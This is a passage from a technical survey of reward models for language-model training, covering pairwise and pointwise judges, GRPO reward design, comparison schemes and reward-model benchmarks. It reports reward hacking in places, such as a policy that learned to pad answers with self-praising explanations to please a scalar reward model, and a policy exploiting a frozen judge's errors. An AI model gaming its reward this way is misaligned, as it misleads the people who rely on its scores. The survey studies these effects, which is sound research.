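The guidelines also link the ranking to the helpfulness ratings. "Slightly better" goes with a gap of 0 or 1 between the two ratings, "better" with 1 or 2, and "much better" with 2 or more. The two ratings therefore predict the ranking fairly well. The ranking mainly adds the order of two equally rated answers, plus a slightly finer measure of the gap when the ratings differ.

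To get one preference label per pair, the team combined the three most similar annotations, as it had for HelpSteer2.

### The training reward

The reward model learns by reinforcement learning with GRPO, writing eight judgements of each pair. Let p₁ and p₂ be the predicted helpfulness scores, p_r the predicted ranking, and g₁, g₂ and g_r the corresponding labels. The reward for a judgement is

R = −|p₁ − g₁| − |p₂ − g₂| − |p_r − g_r| − 10 · (1 if the format is wrong, otherwise 0)

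Suppose both answers have a labelled score of 3 and the ranking is also labelled 3. A judgement that predicts scores of 4 and 3 and a ranking of 2 is off by one on the first score and one on the ranking, so it earns −2. A judgement that gets all three numbers right earns 0.

This reward determines how high the scores should be, unlike the rewards of PaTaRM, IRPM and CE-RM. If a model with accurate scores lowered both by 1 and kept the same ranking, its reward would fall from 0 to −2.

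The reward gives no special weight to picking the right winner. If people found the first answer slightly better, the correct ranking is 3. Predicting 4, which picks the wrong winner, lowers the reward by 1 point, the same as predicting 2, which picks the right winner but overstates its lead. The reward also doesn't require the scores and the ranking to agree, because the formula compares each number only with its own label. A model could score the answers 4 and 3 and still rank the second one higher.

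Wang, Zeng and colleagues had used the same reward a few months earlier with a format penalty of 100. The size of the penalty matters because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which a large penalty inflates. Suppose seven of eight judgements follow the format, and two receive a reward of −1, three −2 and two −3. The eighth would have received −2 but breaks the format. With a penalty of 100, the advantages of the seven range only from +0.35 to +0.41, so training hardly distinguishes accurate judgements from inaccurate ones. With a penalty of 10, they range from +0.07 to +0.67.

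For Nemotron 3 Nano, NVIDIA trained the reward model from Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking, an open reasoning model about seven times the size of the policy. The training data included HelpSteer3, human preferences from a public chatbot comparison site, and synthetic safety examples. NVIDIA included every pair in both orders to counter position bias.

### Sixteen answers in a ring

During policy training, Nemotron 3 Nano writes 16 answers to each prompt, and every answer needs a reward. Comparing every pair would take 120 judgements per prompt. Nemotron-Cascade 2, discussed in the next section, does this, but for Nemotron 3 Nano, NVIDIA arranged the answers in a ring. The reward model compares the first answer with the second, the second with the third, and so on, up to the sixteenth with the first. This takes 16 judgements per prompt, so a batch of 128 prompts needs 2,048 judgements instead of 15,360.

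Each answer appears in two comparisons, once in first position and once in second. If the reward model favours the first position by a constant amount, every answer benefits once and the effect cancels out. A bias that varies from pair to pair remains, because the model scores each pair in only one order.

An answer's reward is the average of its two scores. The ranking matters only if a comparison produces two equal scores. In that case a program adds 3.5 minus the ranking to the first answer's score and subtracts the same amount from the second's. With three answers, A, B and C, the results could look like this:

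| Comparison | Scores | Ranking | Scores after the tie-break |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 4 and 4 | 3 | 4.5 and 3.5 |
| B, then C | 4 and 2 | ignored | 4 and 2 |
| C, then A | 3 and 4 | ignored | 3 and 4 |

The averages are 4.25 for A, 3.75 for B and 2.5 for C, which GRPO turns into advantages of about +1.02, +0.34 and −1.36. Without the tie-break, A and B would both average 4, and training would not favour either over the other.

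C scored 2 next to B but 3 next to A. The reward model takes both answers as input, so each score depends partly on the other answer, and averaging two scores removes only some of that dependence. Whitehouse and colleagues found a related effect in a 32B J1 judge trained to evaluate answers both singly and in pairs. It scored the better and worse answers further apart when given both together.

Even so, separate scores make such a sparse set of comparisons usable. If the reward model only picked the winner of each pair, each answer in the ring would have zero, one or two wins. A mediocre answer between two bad ones would get the same reward as the best answer in the group. With separate scores, the model can still give the mediocre answer a 3.

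When two answers have the same score, the ranking breaks the tie. A ranking of 3 separates them by one point, the same gap as between scores of 4 and 3. A ranking of 2 separates them by three points, more than the gap between scores of 5 and 3. The annotation guidelines discourage combining tied scores with a ranking of 2, since they pair equal ratings with "slightly better", but the training reward doesn't rule it out. When the scores differ, the program ignores the ranking, even if it contradicts them.

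Averaging repeated judgements also breaks most ties, as it did with IRPM. Whitehouse and colleagues' 70B pointwise judge gave equal scores in 13.7% of PPE Correctness pairs. Averaging 32 scores per answer raised the share of pairs in which the better answer scored higher from 65.0% to 74.8%. But this averaging requires 32 times as many critiques, while a model that also ranks the pair takes the ranking from a critique it has already written.

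### Length control

When NVIDIA trained the policy on these rewards alone, its responses quickly grew longer, mostly in the reasoning before the final answer. The reward model is given only the final answer, so it can't have been rewarding long reasoning directly. NVIDIA compares this to the growth seen in training on mathematics and code, where models learn to reason longer to earn more reward. Chat prompts seldom need that much reasoning, so the team added a length adjustment.

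The adjustment compares each response with the others in its group of 16. For the reasoning part, the weight of response i is

wᵢ = 1 − (ℓᵢ − ℓ_min) / (ℓ_max − ℓ_min)

where ℓᵢ is the length of its reasoning, and ℓ_min and ℓ_max are the shortest and longest in the group. The shortest gets 1 and the longest gets 0. A program subtracts the group's average weight, multiplies the result by 0.5 and adds it to the reward. It then does the same for the length of the answer.

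In the example with three answers, suppose A took 3,000 tokens of reasoning, B took 1,000 and C took 2,000. A loses 0.25 points, B gains 0.25 and C stays the same. This removes A's lead, leaving A and B both with a reward of 4.

A second rule gives a bonus of 0.5 to the response with the shortest reasoning and another 0.5 to the one with the shortest answer. To earn either bonus, a response must also have a quality score at or above the group's 80th percentile, roughly the best four in a group of 16. This keeps the policy from earning bonuses with short but poor answers.

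Because the adjustment is relative, the responses to a hard problem aren't all penalised for the long reasoning it requires. The drawback is that the adjustment doesn't depend on how much the lengths differ, so the shortest response gets the full weight whether the longest is ten tokens longer or ten thousand.

The adjustment for answer length also counters a tendency for preferred answers to be longer. In HelpSteer3, they are longer by an average of 8.7% for general requests and 19.4% for code, but only 3.6% in the multilingual part. Wang, Zeng and colleagues trained scalar models on different parts of the data and tested them on RM-Bench. The model trained on the English parts chose a short correct answer over a short flawed one 84.6% of the time, but over a long flawed one only 59.8% of the time. For the model trained on the multilingual part, the figures were 84.7% and 78.3%.

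*Nemotron 3 Nano* reports that verbosity fell by 30% during training without a loss of accuracy. It doesn't separate the effect of the adjustment from that of the bonuses.

### Does the second output help?

Neither NVIDIA project trained the same reward model with only the scores or only the ranking, so their results don't show what the combination contributes. Nemotron 3 Nano did well on the second version of Arena-Hard, scoring 72.1 on hard prompts and 63.2 on creative writing, compared with 49.6 and 66.0 for a Qwen3 model of similar size. But it had also gone through supervised fine-tuning and two rounds of reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, and NVIDIA didn't compare it with a version trained with another reward model.

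Wang, Zeng and colleagues compared the design with scalar models trained on the HelpSteer3 preferences:

| Reward model | Starting model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | Llama 3.3 70B | 78.5 | 68.9 |
| Generative | Llama 3.3 70B | 72.5 | 53.4 |
| Generative | Nemotron Super 49B | 82.7 | 75.1 |
| Generative, average of 32 judgements | Nemotron Super 49B | 84.0 | 78.6 |

When both versions started from the same model, the scalar one was clearly better. The generative version overtook it only when started from Nemotron Super 49B, a smaller model derived from the Llama one and trained to reason. Its advantage therefore depends on reasoning ability it had before reward training. It also took 3,264 hours to train on an eight-GPU machine, compared with 30 for the scalar model. In May 2025, the team considered generative reward models much less practical for reinforcement learning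 because of the compute they require. By December, NVIDIA was using a much larger one for reinforcement learning, and the ring helped limit the number of judgements.

J1 provides the most direct test of extra outputs. Whitehouse and colleagues trained three 8B judges that read both answers together. One produced only a verdict, one only a score for each answer, and one produced both.

| Output | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | RewardBench | JudgeBench | RM-Bench | FollowBenchEval |
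|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | 60.3 | 59.2 | 85.7 | 42.0 | 73.4 | 48.3 |
| Two scores | 60.7 | 59.7 | 85.8 | 41.7 | 72.3 | 46.3 |
| Two scores and a verdict | 59.7 | 59.3 | 85.1 | 41.4 | 71.5 | 41.0 |

The judge that wrote both scores and a verdict had the lowest result on five of the six benchmarks. Most of the gaps are small, and the largest is on FollowBenchEval, which has only 205 pairs. Writing additional numbers evidently doesn't improve a judgement by itself. But J1's synthetic pairs have no human ratings, so this judge's reward depended only on its verdict, whatever scores it wrote. NVIDIA's reward model has a label for each number, and those labels might help, as ratings helped the scalar model SMORM. No published comparison has tested this for a generative model that writes scores and a ranking together.

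### Learning both formats in one model

A model can also learn pointwise and pairwise judging as separate tasks and perform whichever one a user needs. An early example is a judge that Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024), in *Prometheus 2*, built by merging two models. They fine-tuned one copy of Mistral 7B to score a single answer from 1 to 5 and another copy to pick the better of two answers. They then combined the two sets of weights. In the simplest version, each weight of the merged model is

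α · (weight in the rating model) + (1 − α) · (weight in the ranking model)

The published models use a variant of this average.

The training data covered 20,000 instructions with five answers each, one for every score from 1 to 5. Kim and colleagues paired these same answers, marked the higher-scored answer in each pair as preferred, and had GPT-4 write a comparison of the two. The ranking model's training data therefore added written comparisons, but no preferences that the ratings didn't already contain.

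| 7B model | Ratings: correlation with GPT-4 | Pairs: accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on ratings only | 0.54 | 64.8% |
| Trained on pairs only | – | 72.6% |
| Trained on both at once | 0.49 | 73.1% |
| Merged | 0.62 | 73.5% |

Training on both formats at once made the ratings worse, but merging improved them. The merged model's average correlation of 0.62 may be slightly too high, because the paper gives two values for one of the three correlations averaged, and the lower value would make the average 0.61. Accuracy on pairs improved by less than a percentage point over the model trained only on pairs. In the larger version, built on Mixtral 8x7B, it rose from 75.4% to 79.2%.

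Merging two models of the same type didn't give the same benefit. When Kim and colleagues merged two rating models trained with different random seeds, the correlation was 0.52, and two merged ranking models reached 72.2% accuracy on pairs. When the team varied α, ratings were most accurate with equal weights, and pairwise verdicts were most accurate with 30% of the weight on the rating model. This suggests that comparisons helped ratings more than ratings helped comparisons. Kim and colleagues tentatively suggest that merging beat joint training because the two tasks may be similar enough to combine but different enough to benefit from separate training.

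Joint training had the opposite result in J1. Whitehouse and colleagues trained a Qwen3-32B judge on both single answers and pairs, using the same preference pairs for both formats. They compared it on PPE Correctness with judges trained on only one format each.

| 32B judge | Pairs: right in one order | Pairs: right in both orders | Single answers: better one scored higher | Single answers: ties |
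|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on one format | 74.6% | 65.2% | 69.3% | 13.0% |
| Trained on both | 76.8% | 67.0% | 70.6% | 10.5% |

The jointly trained judge was more accurate in both formats, without any extra labels. But it changed its verdict more often when the answers in a pair were swapped, in 17.0% of cases compared with 14.5%. The accuracy figures imply a smaller increase, from 18.4% to 19.0%, in the share of pairs it judged correctly in only one order.

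The output format may partly explain the different outcomes. The joint J1 judge writes scores from 0 to 10 whether it sees one answer or two, so what it learns about the scale in one task carries over to the other. Prometheus 2 had to produce a score in one task and the letter of the winner in the other. The two judges were also trained differently. Prometheus 2 imitated feedback written by GPT-4, while J1 used reinforcement learning and started from a much more capable model.

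## Turning judgements into rewards for reinforcement learning

The training algorithm must turn a reward model's judgement into an advantage for each answer before the judgement can change the policy. In the basic update Lambert describes in *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of the textbook on learning from human feedback, the algorithm finds the change in the network's weights that would make an answer more likely and multiplies it by the advantage. Verdicts on pairs must be converted before the algorithm can use them this way, and the method of conversion determines how often the judge has to run and how much of its judgement reaches the policy.

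### What training does with a score

GRPO ignores the overall level of a group's scores, but the level still matters for other decisions, such as which prompts to discard. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the training of an NVIDIA model with 30 billion parameters. In one stage, the policy repaired faulty code and another language model scored the repairs. The team discarded every prompt where no repair scored above 0.5, because such prompts made training less stable and less effective. A reward based only on wins couldn't support this rule, since the best of 16 failed repairs still beats the other 15.

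Scores can also tie, and training can't favour one tied answer over another. If a judge gives whole numbers from 1 to 10, a group of 16 answers always contains ties.

Rewards from a checking program often tie too. In *Reasoning Arena*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8B model from Mistral AI on science and mathematics problems, with a group of eight answers per problem. In 43% to 47% of groups, the answers were either all correct or all wrong. Standard training discarded these groups, because the policy can't learn from tied rewards, and generated replacements, so each training step needed an average of 908 answers. When a judge ranked the answers in those groups instead, a step needed about 455.

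### The number of judge calls

A judge that compares answers can distinguish between two that would both get a 7 if scored separately, but its verdict must then be converted into a reward for each answer. Developers have used several conversion methods, some of which require much more computation than others.

| Method | Calls for n answers | 16 answers | 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate score for each answer | n | 16 | 100 |
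| Every pair | n(n − 1)/2 | 120 | 4,950 |
| Up to three opponents for each new answer | 3n − 6 | 42 | 294 |
| Ring of neighbouring answers | n | 16 | 100 |
| Fixed reference answer | n | 16 | 100 |
| Reference drawn from the group | n − 1 | 15 | 99 |
| Knockout tournament | n − 1 | 15 | 99 |

Judging each pair in both orders doubles the number of comparisons. A model that reads the whole group at once, such as RewardAnything from Yu and colleagues, needs only one call.

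### Comparing every pair

After comparing every pair, a program can reward each answer with its *win rate*, the fraction of the other n − 1 answers that it beat. *ArenaRL* (2026), which tests tournament formats for training agents on open-ended tasks, uses this method as the standard for judging formats that need less computation, but describes it as needing too much computation for large groups.

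Suppose a judge's pairwise comparisons consistently rank four answers A, B, C and D, from best to worst. Their win rates are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, which GRPO turns into advantages of about +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. These numbers are the same whether D is slightly worse than C or dangerously wrong.

Separate scores can preserve the difference. Scores of 9, 8.5, 8 and 7.5 give the same advantages as the win rates, because both are evenly spaced. If D's score falls to 2, the advantages become +0.75, +0.57, +0.40 and −1.72. Training now mostly discourages D, and C's advantage turns positive.

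Win rates also exaggerate trivial differences. Any strict ranking of four answers produces the same four advantages, so a group whose answers differ only in style changes the policy as much as a group with one very bad answer. If the answers are equally good and the judge must name a winner in every comparison, the win rates are mostly noise. Zhou and colleagues reduce this problem by letting the judge declare a tie, which counts as half a win for each answer.

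To get a better training signal for Nemotron-Cascade 2, Yang, Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA compared every pair of answers instead of using the ring. Each answer is compared with 15 others instead of two, so a single unusual answer has less influence on another's reward. They used the same kind of judge as for Nemotron 3 Nano and combined its scores in the same way, rather than using plain win rates, so the rewards can still reflect how much better one answer is.

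In one run of 160 steps, this stage of training raised the policy's score on the second version of Arena-Hard from 71.5 to 80.7 for hard prompts and from 40.6 to 71.2 for creative writing. The figures don't include a run with the ring, so they don't show whether the extra comparisons were worth 7.5 times as many judge calls.

### Choosing informative opponents

Zhou and colleagues reduced the number of comparisons by choosing them while the policy was still generating answers. They compared each new answer with the best, the median and the worst of those already finished. With eight answers, this takes at most 18 comparisons, instead of the 28 needed to compare every pair.

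A program fits a Bradley-Terry model to the group's results to estimate a hidden score for each answer, then rescales these scores to rewards between 0 and 1. The model takes the strength of each opponent into account. A plain win rate would be misleading because the answers face different opponents. The current best answer is compared with almost every newcomer, while most newcomers are compared with only three others.

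The experiments compare scores and verdicts within the same training method. The table gives the policy's average over six mathematics, science and code benchmarks, and the average number of judge calls per group of eight answers.

| Source of the reward | Average | Judge calls |
|---|---|---|
| Checking program only | 46.3 | 0 |
| Judge scores every group | 47.3 | 8 |
| Judge compares all pairs in every group | 51.6 | 28 |
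| Program; judge scores groups where it gives equal rewards | 51.3 | 3.8 |
| Program; judge compares all pairs in those groups | 53.5 | 12.5 |
| Program; judge compares chosen opponents in those groups | 53.9 | 7.7 |

Comparing answers beat scoring them separately by 2.2 points when the judge handled only the groups that the program couldn't separate. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of scoring reasoning consistently without another answer to compare it with. However, their pointwise judge used a rubric that allowed only scores of 0, 0.5 and 1, or a very similar one. Such a coarse scale must often produce ties, and a finer one might have closed part of the gap.

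The method also rewards the best attempt in a group where every answer is wrong. In these groups, the judge rated structured attempts, such as deriving a pattern from small cases, above unsupported guesses. This is sensible, but it makes the policy's reward depend entirely on the judge's rating of the reasoning. The main judge had 685 billion parameters, compared with the policy's 8 billion, so each call took a lot of compute.

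### A fixed reference answer

A judge can instead compare every answer with one reference answer. *Each Prompt Matters* (Shopee LLM Team, 2025) uses this method for the reasoning model CompassMax-V3-Thinking. When a prompt has a reference answer, the judge decides whether the policy's answer is better, similar or worse. The reward is 1 for "better" or "similar" and 0 for "worse".

Shopee chose this design to prevent what it calls *advantage flipping*, where an answer near the group's average gets an advantage with the wrong sign. The team attributes the problem to the uneven scale of Bradley-Terry scores. In the example with four answers, C's advantage changed from −0.45 to +0.40 only because D's score fell. That change is reasonable if D is terrible, but not if the low score is an error by the reward model. With a fixed reference, C's reward depends only on whether it matches the reference.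 If A and B match it and C and D don't, the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1, however bad D is.

The drawback is that A and B get the same reward. Once all the policy's answers in a group match the reference, they also get the same reward, and every advantage is zero. Shopee tried to make such uninformative groups less common in several ways, including larger groups and penalties for excessive length and repetition, but about 5% of groups still had equal rewards.

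The judge is an 8B generative model. Its training followed the RM-R1 method but added a tie option, with about 6,000 tied pairs as examples. On Shopee's own test set it was right 83.8% of the time, compared with 64.3% for an 8B scalar model based on Skywork-Reward-V2. It recognised 98.8% of ties, while the scalar model recognised 51.2%. The scalar model is at a disadvantage in this test because it produces only a number, so someone has to decide how small a difference counts as a tie.

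### Rewarding the probability of a win

Xu, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF*, keep more of the judge's information. Their judge, developed at ByteDance, reads a policy's answer y and a reference answer y\*, and answers "yes" or "no" to the question of whether one is better than the other. It writes no critique. The reward is the probability of a win, averaged over both orders:

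reward = ½ · [P("yes", y is better than y\*) + P("no", y\* is better than y)]

If the two answers are identical, the reward is exactly 0.5, whatever the judge's position bias. Each answer needs two judge calls, but each call produces only one word.

The reward rises more slowly as the policy gets further ahead of the reference. Under the Bradley-Terry model, raising an answer's lead from 0 to 1 increases its probability of winning from 0.50 to 0.73, while raising the lead from 3 to 4 increases that probability only from 0.95 to 0.98. Xu and colleagues argue that this keeps the policy from pursuing ever higher scores on prompts where it already does well. They used PPO, which doesn't standardise rewards within each group as GRPO does. Standardising would magnify the small differences again, which is why the exact preference reward failed in IRPM.

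In PPO, the value model must predict a reward that depends on the reference answer, which the policy never receives. The team tested the value model with and without access to that answer. Access gave better results in five of six areas, including reasoning, where the score was 39.5 with access and 36.8 without.

In the main experiment, the team trained a 70B policy once with this method and once with ordinary PPO and a pointwise reward model. The pairwise method averaged 52.3 on ByteDance's internal tests, and the ordinary one 50.9. The pairwise method also scored higher on six of eight public benchmarks, by as much as 4.0 points on the reasoning test KOR-Bench. It scored lower on the other two, including code, where it got 45.9 against 47.4. The two setups differed in both the reward model and the use of a reference, so we can't tell from this comparison which of them helped.

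The choice of reference answer mattered as well. For each prompt, Xu and colleagues sampled n answers from the model before reinforcement learning and kept the one that a pointwise reward model scored highest. A smaller policy's overall score varied as follows:

| Reference answer | Overall score of the trained policy |
|---|---|
| Single random answer | 39.2 |
| Worst of 5 | 40.1 |
| Best of 5 | 40.7 |
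| Best of 15 | 41.4 |
| Best of 30 | 41.7 |
| Best of 50 | 41.2 |

A better reference leaves the policy more room to improve before it wins every comparison. Xu and colleagues attribute the decline after 30 to errors in the pointwise model, which are more likely to determine the choice when there are more candidates. They think the worst of five beat a random answer because its quality varied less between prompts, so a win meant roughly the same thing each time. The differences are small, and the last explanation is only a suggestion.

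### A reference from the policy's own answers

A fixed reference answer becomes too easy to beat as the policy improves. For this reason, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-Zero*, decided against using a good answer from an earlier round of training. They instead pick one answer at random from the current group, and the judge compares each of the others with it. An answer gets +1 if it wins and −1 otherwise. They use these values directly as advantages, without GRPO's standardisation.

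In the earlier example, with B as the reference, A gets +1, and C and D get −1. With C as the reference, A and B get +1 and D gets −1. Averaged over all opponents, the four answers would receive +1, +1/3, −1/3 and −1, which is a rescaled win rate. Using a single random reference therefore gives a noisy estimate of the result of comparing every pair, but needs fewer comparisons. The method treats a tie as a loss, which pulls the average advantage slightly below zero.

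If the reference happens to be the best or worst answer, almost every comparison has the same result. Jia and colleagues drop groups whose rewards are too one-sided, keeping a group of 16 only if roughly 4 to 12 answers win. If the answers have a strict order and the judge makes no mistakes, this rule discards around 40% of groups simply because the random reference lies near one end.

The Alibaba team trained a 32B judge on Chinese writing and used it to train Qwen3-32B-Base. For comparison, they trained the same policy with GRPO and a scalar reward model.

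| Policy | Team's writing test | Mean length | Mean length of self-explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.23 | – | – |
| Scalar model and GRPO | 2.83 | 1,872 | 417 |
| Pairwise judge and random reference | 3.84 | 1,292 | 58 |

The policy trained with the scalar model learned to add long passages explaining how well it had met the request, and early in training some of its answers were unreadable. It still scored 8.87 on WritingBench, a public benchmark, while the other policy scored 8.29. Jia and colleagues regard this as a flaw in the benchmark. Their own test uses a scalar model trained on people's preferences between answers to the test's prompts.

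On two sets of writing preferences, the scalar model chose the better answer 64.7% and 62.8% of the time, compared with 57.5% and 54.8% for the pairwise judge. The scalar model was trained on about 200,000 preference pairs and the pairwise judge on about 10,000. As in Xu and colleagues' experiment, the reward model and the training method changed together, so the result may be due as much to the random reference as to the judge's critiques.

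Jia and colleagues also trained a policy that had already learned from examples of good writing, and had people compare the results on 166 prompts. The policy trained with the pairwise judge won 47 times and lost 13 against its starting point. Against the policy trained with the scalar model, it won 28 times, lost 18 and tied 120, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Knockout tournaments

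A knockout tournament pairs the answers, eliminates the losers and repeats until one answer remains. It is a natural method for Best-of-N, which only needs a winner. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *PairJudge RM*, built a 7B judge for this purpose, which they first released as Pairwise RM. It reads two solutions to a mathematics problem, checks both and labels each as correct or incorrect. The tournament then works as follows:

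1. **Teams.** A program groups solutions with the same final answer, so that they don't compete with each other.
2. **Matches.** Each solution meets one from another team. A correct solution advances and an incorrect one is eliminated. If both seem correct, one advances at random.
3. **End.** The tournament stops when one solution, or only one team, remains.

The team tested the method on three policies with 16, 32 and 64 solutions per problem. On MATH-500, it chose a correct solution 73.0% of the time on average, compared with 69.4% for a majority vote among the final answers and 66.3% for the best reward model that scored solutions. On harder olympiad problems, the tournament averaged 33.9%, the majority vote 32.8% and the best scoring model 30.0%. The tournament works partly like a majority vote, because a common final answer has more solutions competing for it.

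A more controlled test supports the use of comparisons. The team trained one judge on single solutions and another on pairs of solutions, using the same problems and computing budget. The pairwise judge judged correctness accurately 67.3% of the time, compared with 62.3% for the single-solution judge. In one case, the single-solution judge was given two nearly identical correct solutions and put the probability of being correct at 0.0006 for one and 0.9999 for the other.

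A knockout is less suitable for GRPO, which needs a reward for every answer. With eight answers, four lose in the first round and have no wins, and the second best may be among them if it is drawn against the best. Counting wins would then give it the same reward as the worst answer. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) reports that early elimination of strong answers is rarely a problem in practice, but its tournament only has to find a winner. If the judge gives scores as well as verdicts, the scores can help distinguish between answers. *Knockout LLM Assessment* (2025) gives each answer the average of all the scores it received during the tournament, though an answer that loses in the first round gets only one score.

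### Training on verdicts without a reward

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) avoids the conversion entirely. It trains the policy on preference pairs with a version of the Bradley-Terry loss, in which the policy's own probabilities take the place of a reward model's scores:

loss = −log σ(β · [log(π(y_c)/π₀(y_c)) − log(π(y_r)/π₀(y_r))])

Here π(y) is the probability the policy gives answer y, π₀(y) is that probability before training, and β controls how far the policy may move. If β is 0.1, and the log-probability of the chosen answer has risen by 5 while that of the rejected answer has fallen by 5, then the loss is −log σ(1), or 0.31. The loss falls as the policy shifts probability towards the chosen answer.

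In the online version, the policy generates two new answers, a judge picks the better one, and the policy trains on that pair before generating more. This takes one judge call per pair and doesn't require the judge's preferences to fit on a single scale.

Xu and colleagues object that DPO treats a whole answer as one decision, so the training signal doesn't identify which words made the answer better. They also think DPO uses samples inefficiently. The first objection applies to GRPO too, because it gives every word of an answer the same advantage. PPO's value model can in principle give different advantages to different words.

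### The policy as its own judge

All the methods so far assume a judge separate from the policy. In DeepSeek's 2026 models, the policy is also the judge. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) explains that rules and test cases still provide the rewards for tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, the company prepared training data with rubrics and replaced scalar reward models with a generative reward model that evaluates the policy's answers against those rubrics.

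This reward model is the policy itself, so reinforcement learning improves the same network at both answering requests and judging answers. DeepSeek first trains separate specialists for areas such as mathematics, coding and instruction following, then trains one model to reproduce the abilities of more than ten of them.

The earlier *Aligning Large Language Models by On-Policy Self-Judgment* (2024) trained one model both to write answers and to compare them, so that it could choose its own best answer through a tournament without a second model.

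DeepSeek argues that the judge benefits from the policy's reasoning ability, so its scores are more robust and it needs only a small, varied set of human labels. The description of the reward model gives no measurements to support this, but the argument is plausible. The older DeepSeek-GRM was much better at judging checkable tasks when it had the correct solution, and a judge that can solve more problems itself should need that help less often. Because the judge and the policy share a network, the judge also improves along with the policy instead of falling behind the answers it has to assess.

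The main risk is that the policy and the judge make the same mistakes. Suppose 12 of 16 answers repeat a common misconception and four are correct. If the judge makes the same error, it will give the four correct answers lower rewards, and training will make them rarer. A rubric prevents this only if it covers that specific point. The reward won't reveal the problem, because it rises as more answers repeat the misconception. Developers can use people or judges from other model families to look for such errors, but models trained on similar text may share some of them.

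Other developers have kept the judge separate from the policy. For Nemotron-Cascade 2, NVIDIA used a judge based on Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, which is much larger than the policy and comes from a different family. Zhou and colleagues used an external judge where the checking program gave no guidance. They argue that methods relying on the policy's own word probabilities can't distinguish a rigorous proof from a confident error. This criticism applies less directly to DeepSeek's method, because a model that writes out its judgement can examine the argument.

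Shopee's team trained its judge first and froze it before training the policy. A reward of 0.8 therefore means the same at the end of training as at the beginning, but the judge's mistakes also persist, so the policy has time to learn to exploit them. DeepSeek's judge can correct its mistakes during training, but its rewards may then change because the policy improved or because the judge's standard shifted.

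## Benchmarks for accuracy and generalisation

Developers usually test a reward model on a fixed set of labelled answers before using it to train a policy, because training takes far more compute than testing. The model's *static accuracy* is the share of items on which it picks the answer labelled as better. Static accuracies from two tests are comparable only if both tests handled ties and answer order the same way.

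### What counts as a correct pick

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) set the usual format. The reward model scores the two answers of a preference pair separately and passes if the chosen one gets the higher score. Only the order matters, so scores of 5.1 and 5.0 count the same as 9 and 1.

The usual accuracy formula counts a tie as a mistake, which mainly penalises judges that give whole-number scores. *RMGAP* tested a general language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in several ways. The model picked the better answer of a pair 66.8% of the time as a verifier, where the reward is the probability of particular words, and 58.2% of the time when it ranked four answers at once. When it scored each answer separately, its accuracy was 43.8%, which is below the 50% expected from guessing, probably because of ties.

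*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) gives partial credit for ties. A model earns half a point if the correct answer ties with one other for the top rating, and a third of a point if it ties with two others. A random choice among the tied answers would earn the same on average.

A pairwise judge can look for the line on which two programs differ, whereas a pointwise model has to find the bug without seeing the version that avoids it. But a pairwise judge can contradict itself when the answers swap places. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang et al., 2024) presents each pair of answers to the judge in both orders. The judge passes if it is right twice, or right once with one tie, and fails if its verdicts conflict. Scalar models score each answer once, so they can't contradict themselves in this way.

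A scalar Skywork model scored 62.3% on this test, while the Llama model it was built on scored 40.9% as a judge. Some of that gap comes from the scoring rule, because only the judge loses points to position bias. The rule also lowers the expected score for guessing to 25%, although Tan and colleagues compare judges with a 50% baseline.

Researchers also change the tests, so two scores reported for RewardBench 2 can come from quite different versions of the benchmark. Malik and colleagues have general language models rate each answer separately and also choose among all the answers, then report whichever method works better. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) uses only the second method, drops one of the six domains and sets aside 500 prompts for developing its own approach.

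### What each benchmark isolates

RewardBench mostly tests differences that a careful reader would notice. Many of its ordinary chat pairs compare a strong model's answer with a much weaker model's, such as GPT-4 Turbo's with Alpaca 7B's. In many of the difficult chat pairs, the rejected answer looks good but responds to a slightly different request. The code pairs contrast correct programs with buggy ones. The mathematics pairs contrast human-written reference solutions with a language model's wrong ones, so a reward model might pass some of them by recognising human writing. The best open model of early 2024, ArmoRM, already scored 96.9% on ordinary chat and 76.8% on difficult chat. Researchers still used RewardBench in November 2026, for instance in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026).

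*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests reward models on subtler errors and measures the effect of style separately. GPT-4o wrote most of the answers, both good and bad. In one example, the bad answer says that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum entanglement instead of superposition. A reward model gave the correct answer 4.48, the wrong one 4.47, and a longer version of the wrong one 4.66.

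For the chat prompts, GPT-4o inserted factual errors, and human annotators checked the results. Unit tests and known solutions supplied the labels for code and mathematics. GPT-4o then produced three versions of each answer: short, long in plain text, and long with formatting. Three good and three bad versions give nine comparisons per prompt. The good answer has the richer style in three of them (the easy pairs), the bad answer has it in three (the hard pairs), and the styles match in the rest. A model that always chose the richer style would score 100% on easy pairs, 0% on hard pairs and about 50% overall. The best model of 2024, a scalar Skywork model, scored below chance on the hard pairs and got only 28.4% of the hard mathematics pairs right.

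JudgeBench removes most of the difference in style by taking both answers from the same model. GPT-4o answered difficult questions several times, and the team kept the questions that it got right on some attempts and wrong on others. Known solutions and tests determined the labels. Judging these pairs was about as hard as answering the questions, as GPT-4o judged 56.6% of the pairs correctly and answered 54.6% of the questions correctly. It was better at judging than solving in mathematics (75.0% against 58.9%) but worse in coding (59.5% against 73.8%).

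*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces PPE, a benchmark built to predict the results of policy training. One part uses votes, excluding ties, from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two anonymous models. The other part has 32 answers per prompt from a single model, and a program marks each one right or wrong. A baseline that judged only by verbosity averaged 46% on pairs from this second part and 31% on code. The 32 answers also make over-optimisation visible. On code, many reward models selected worse answers as the number of answers to choose from grew.

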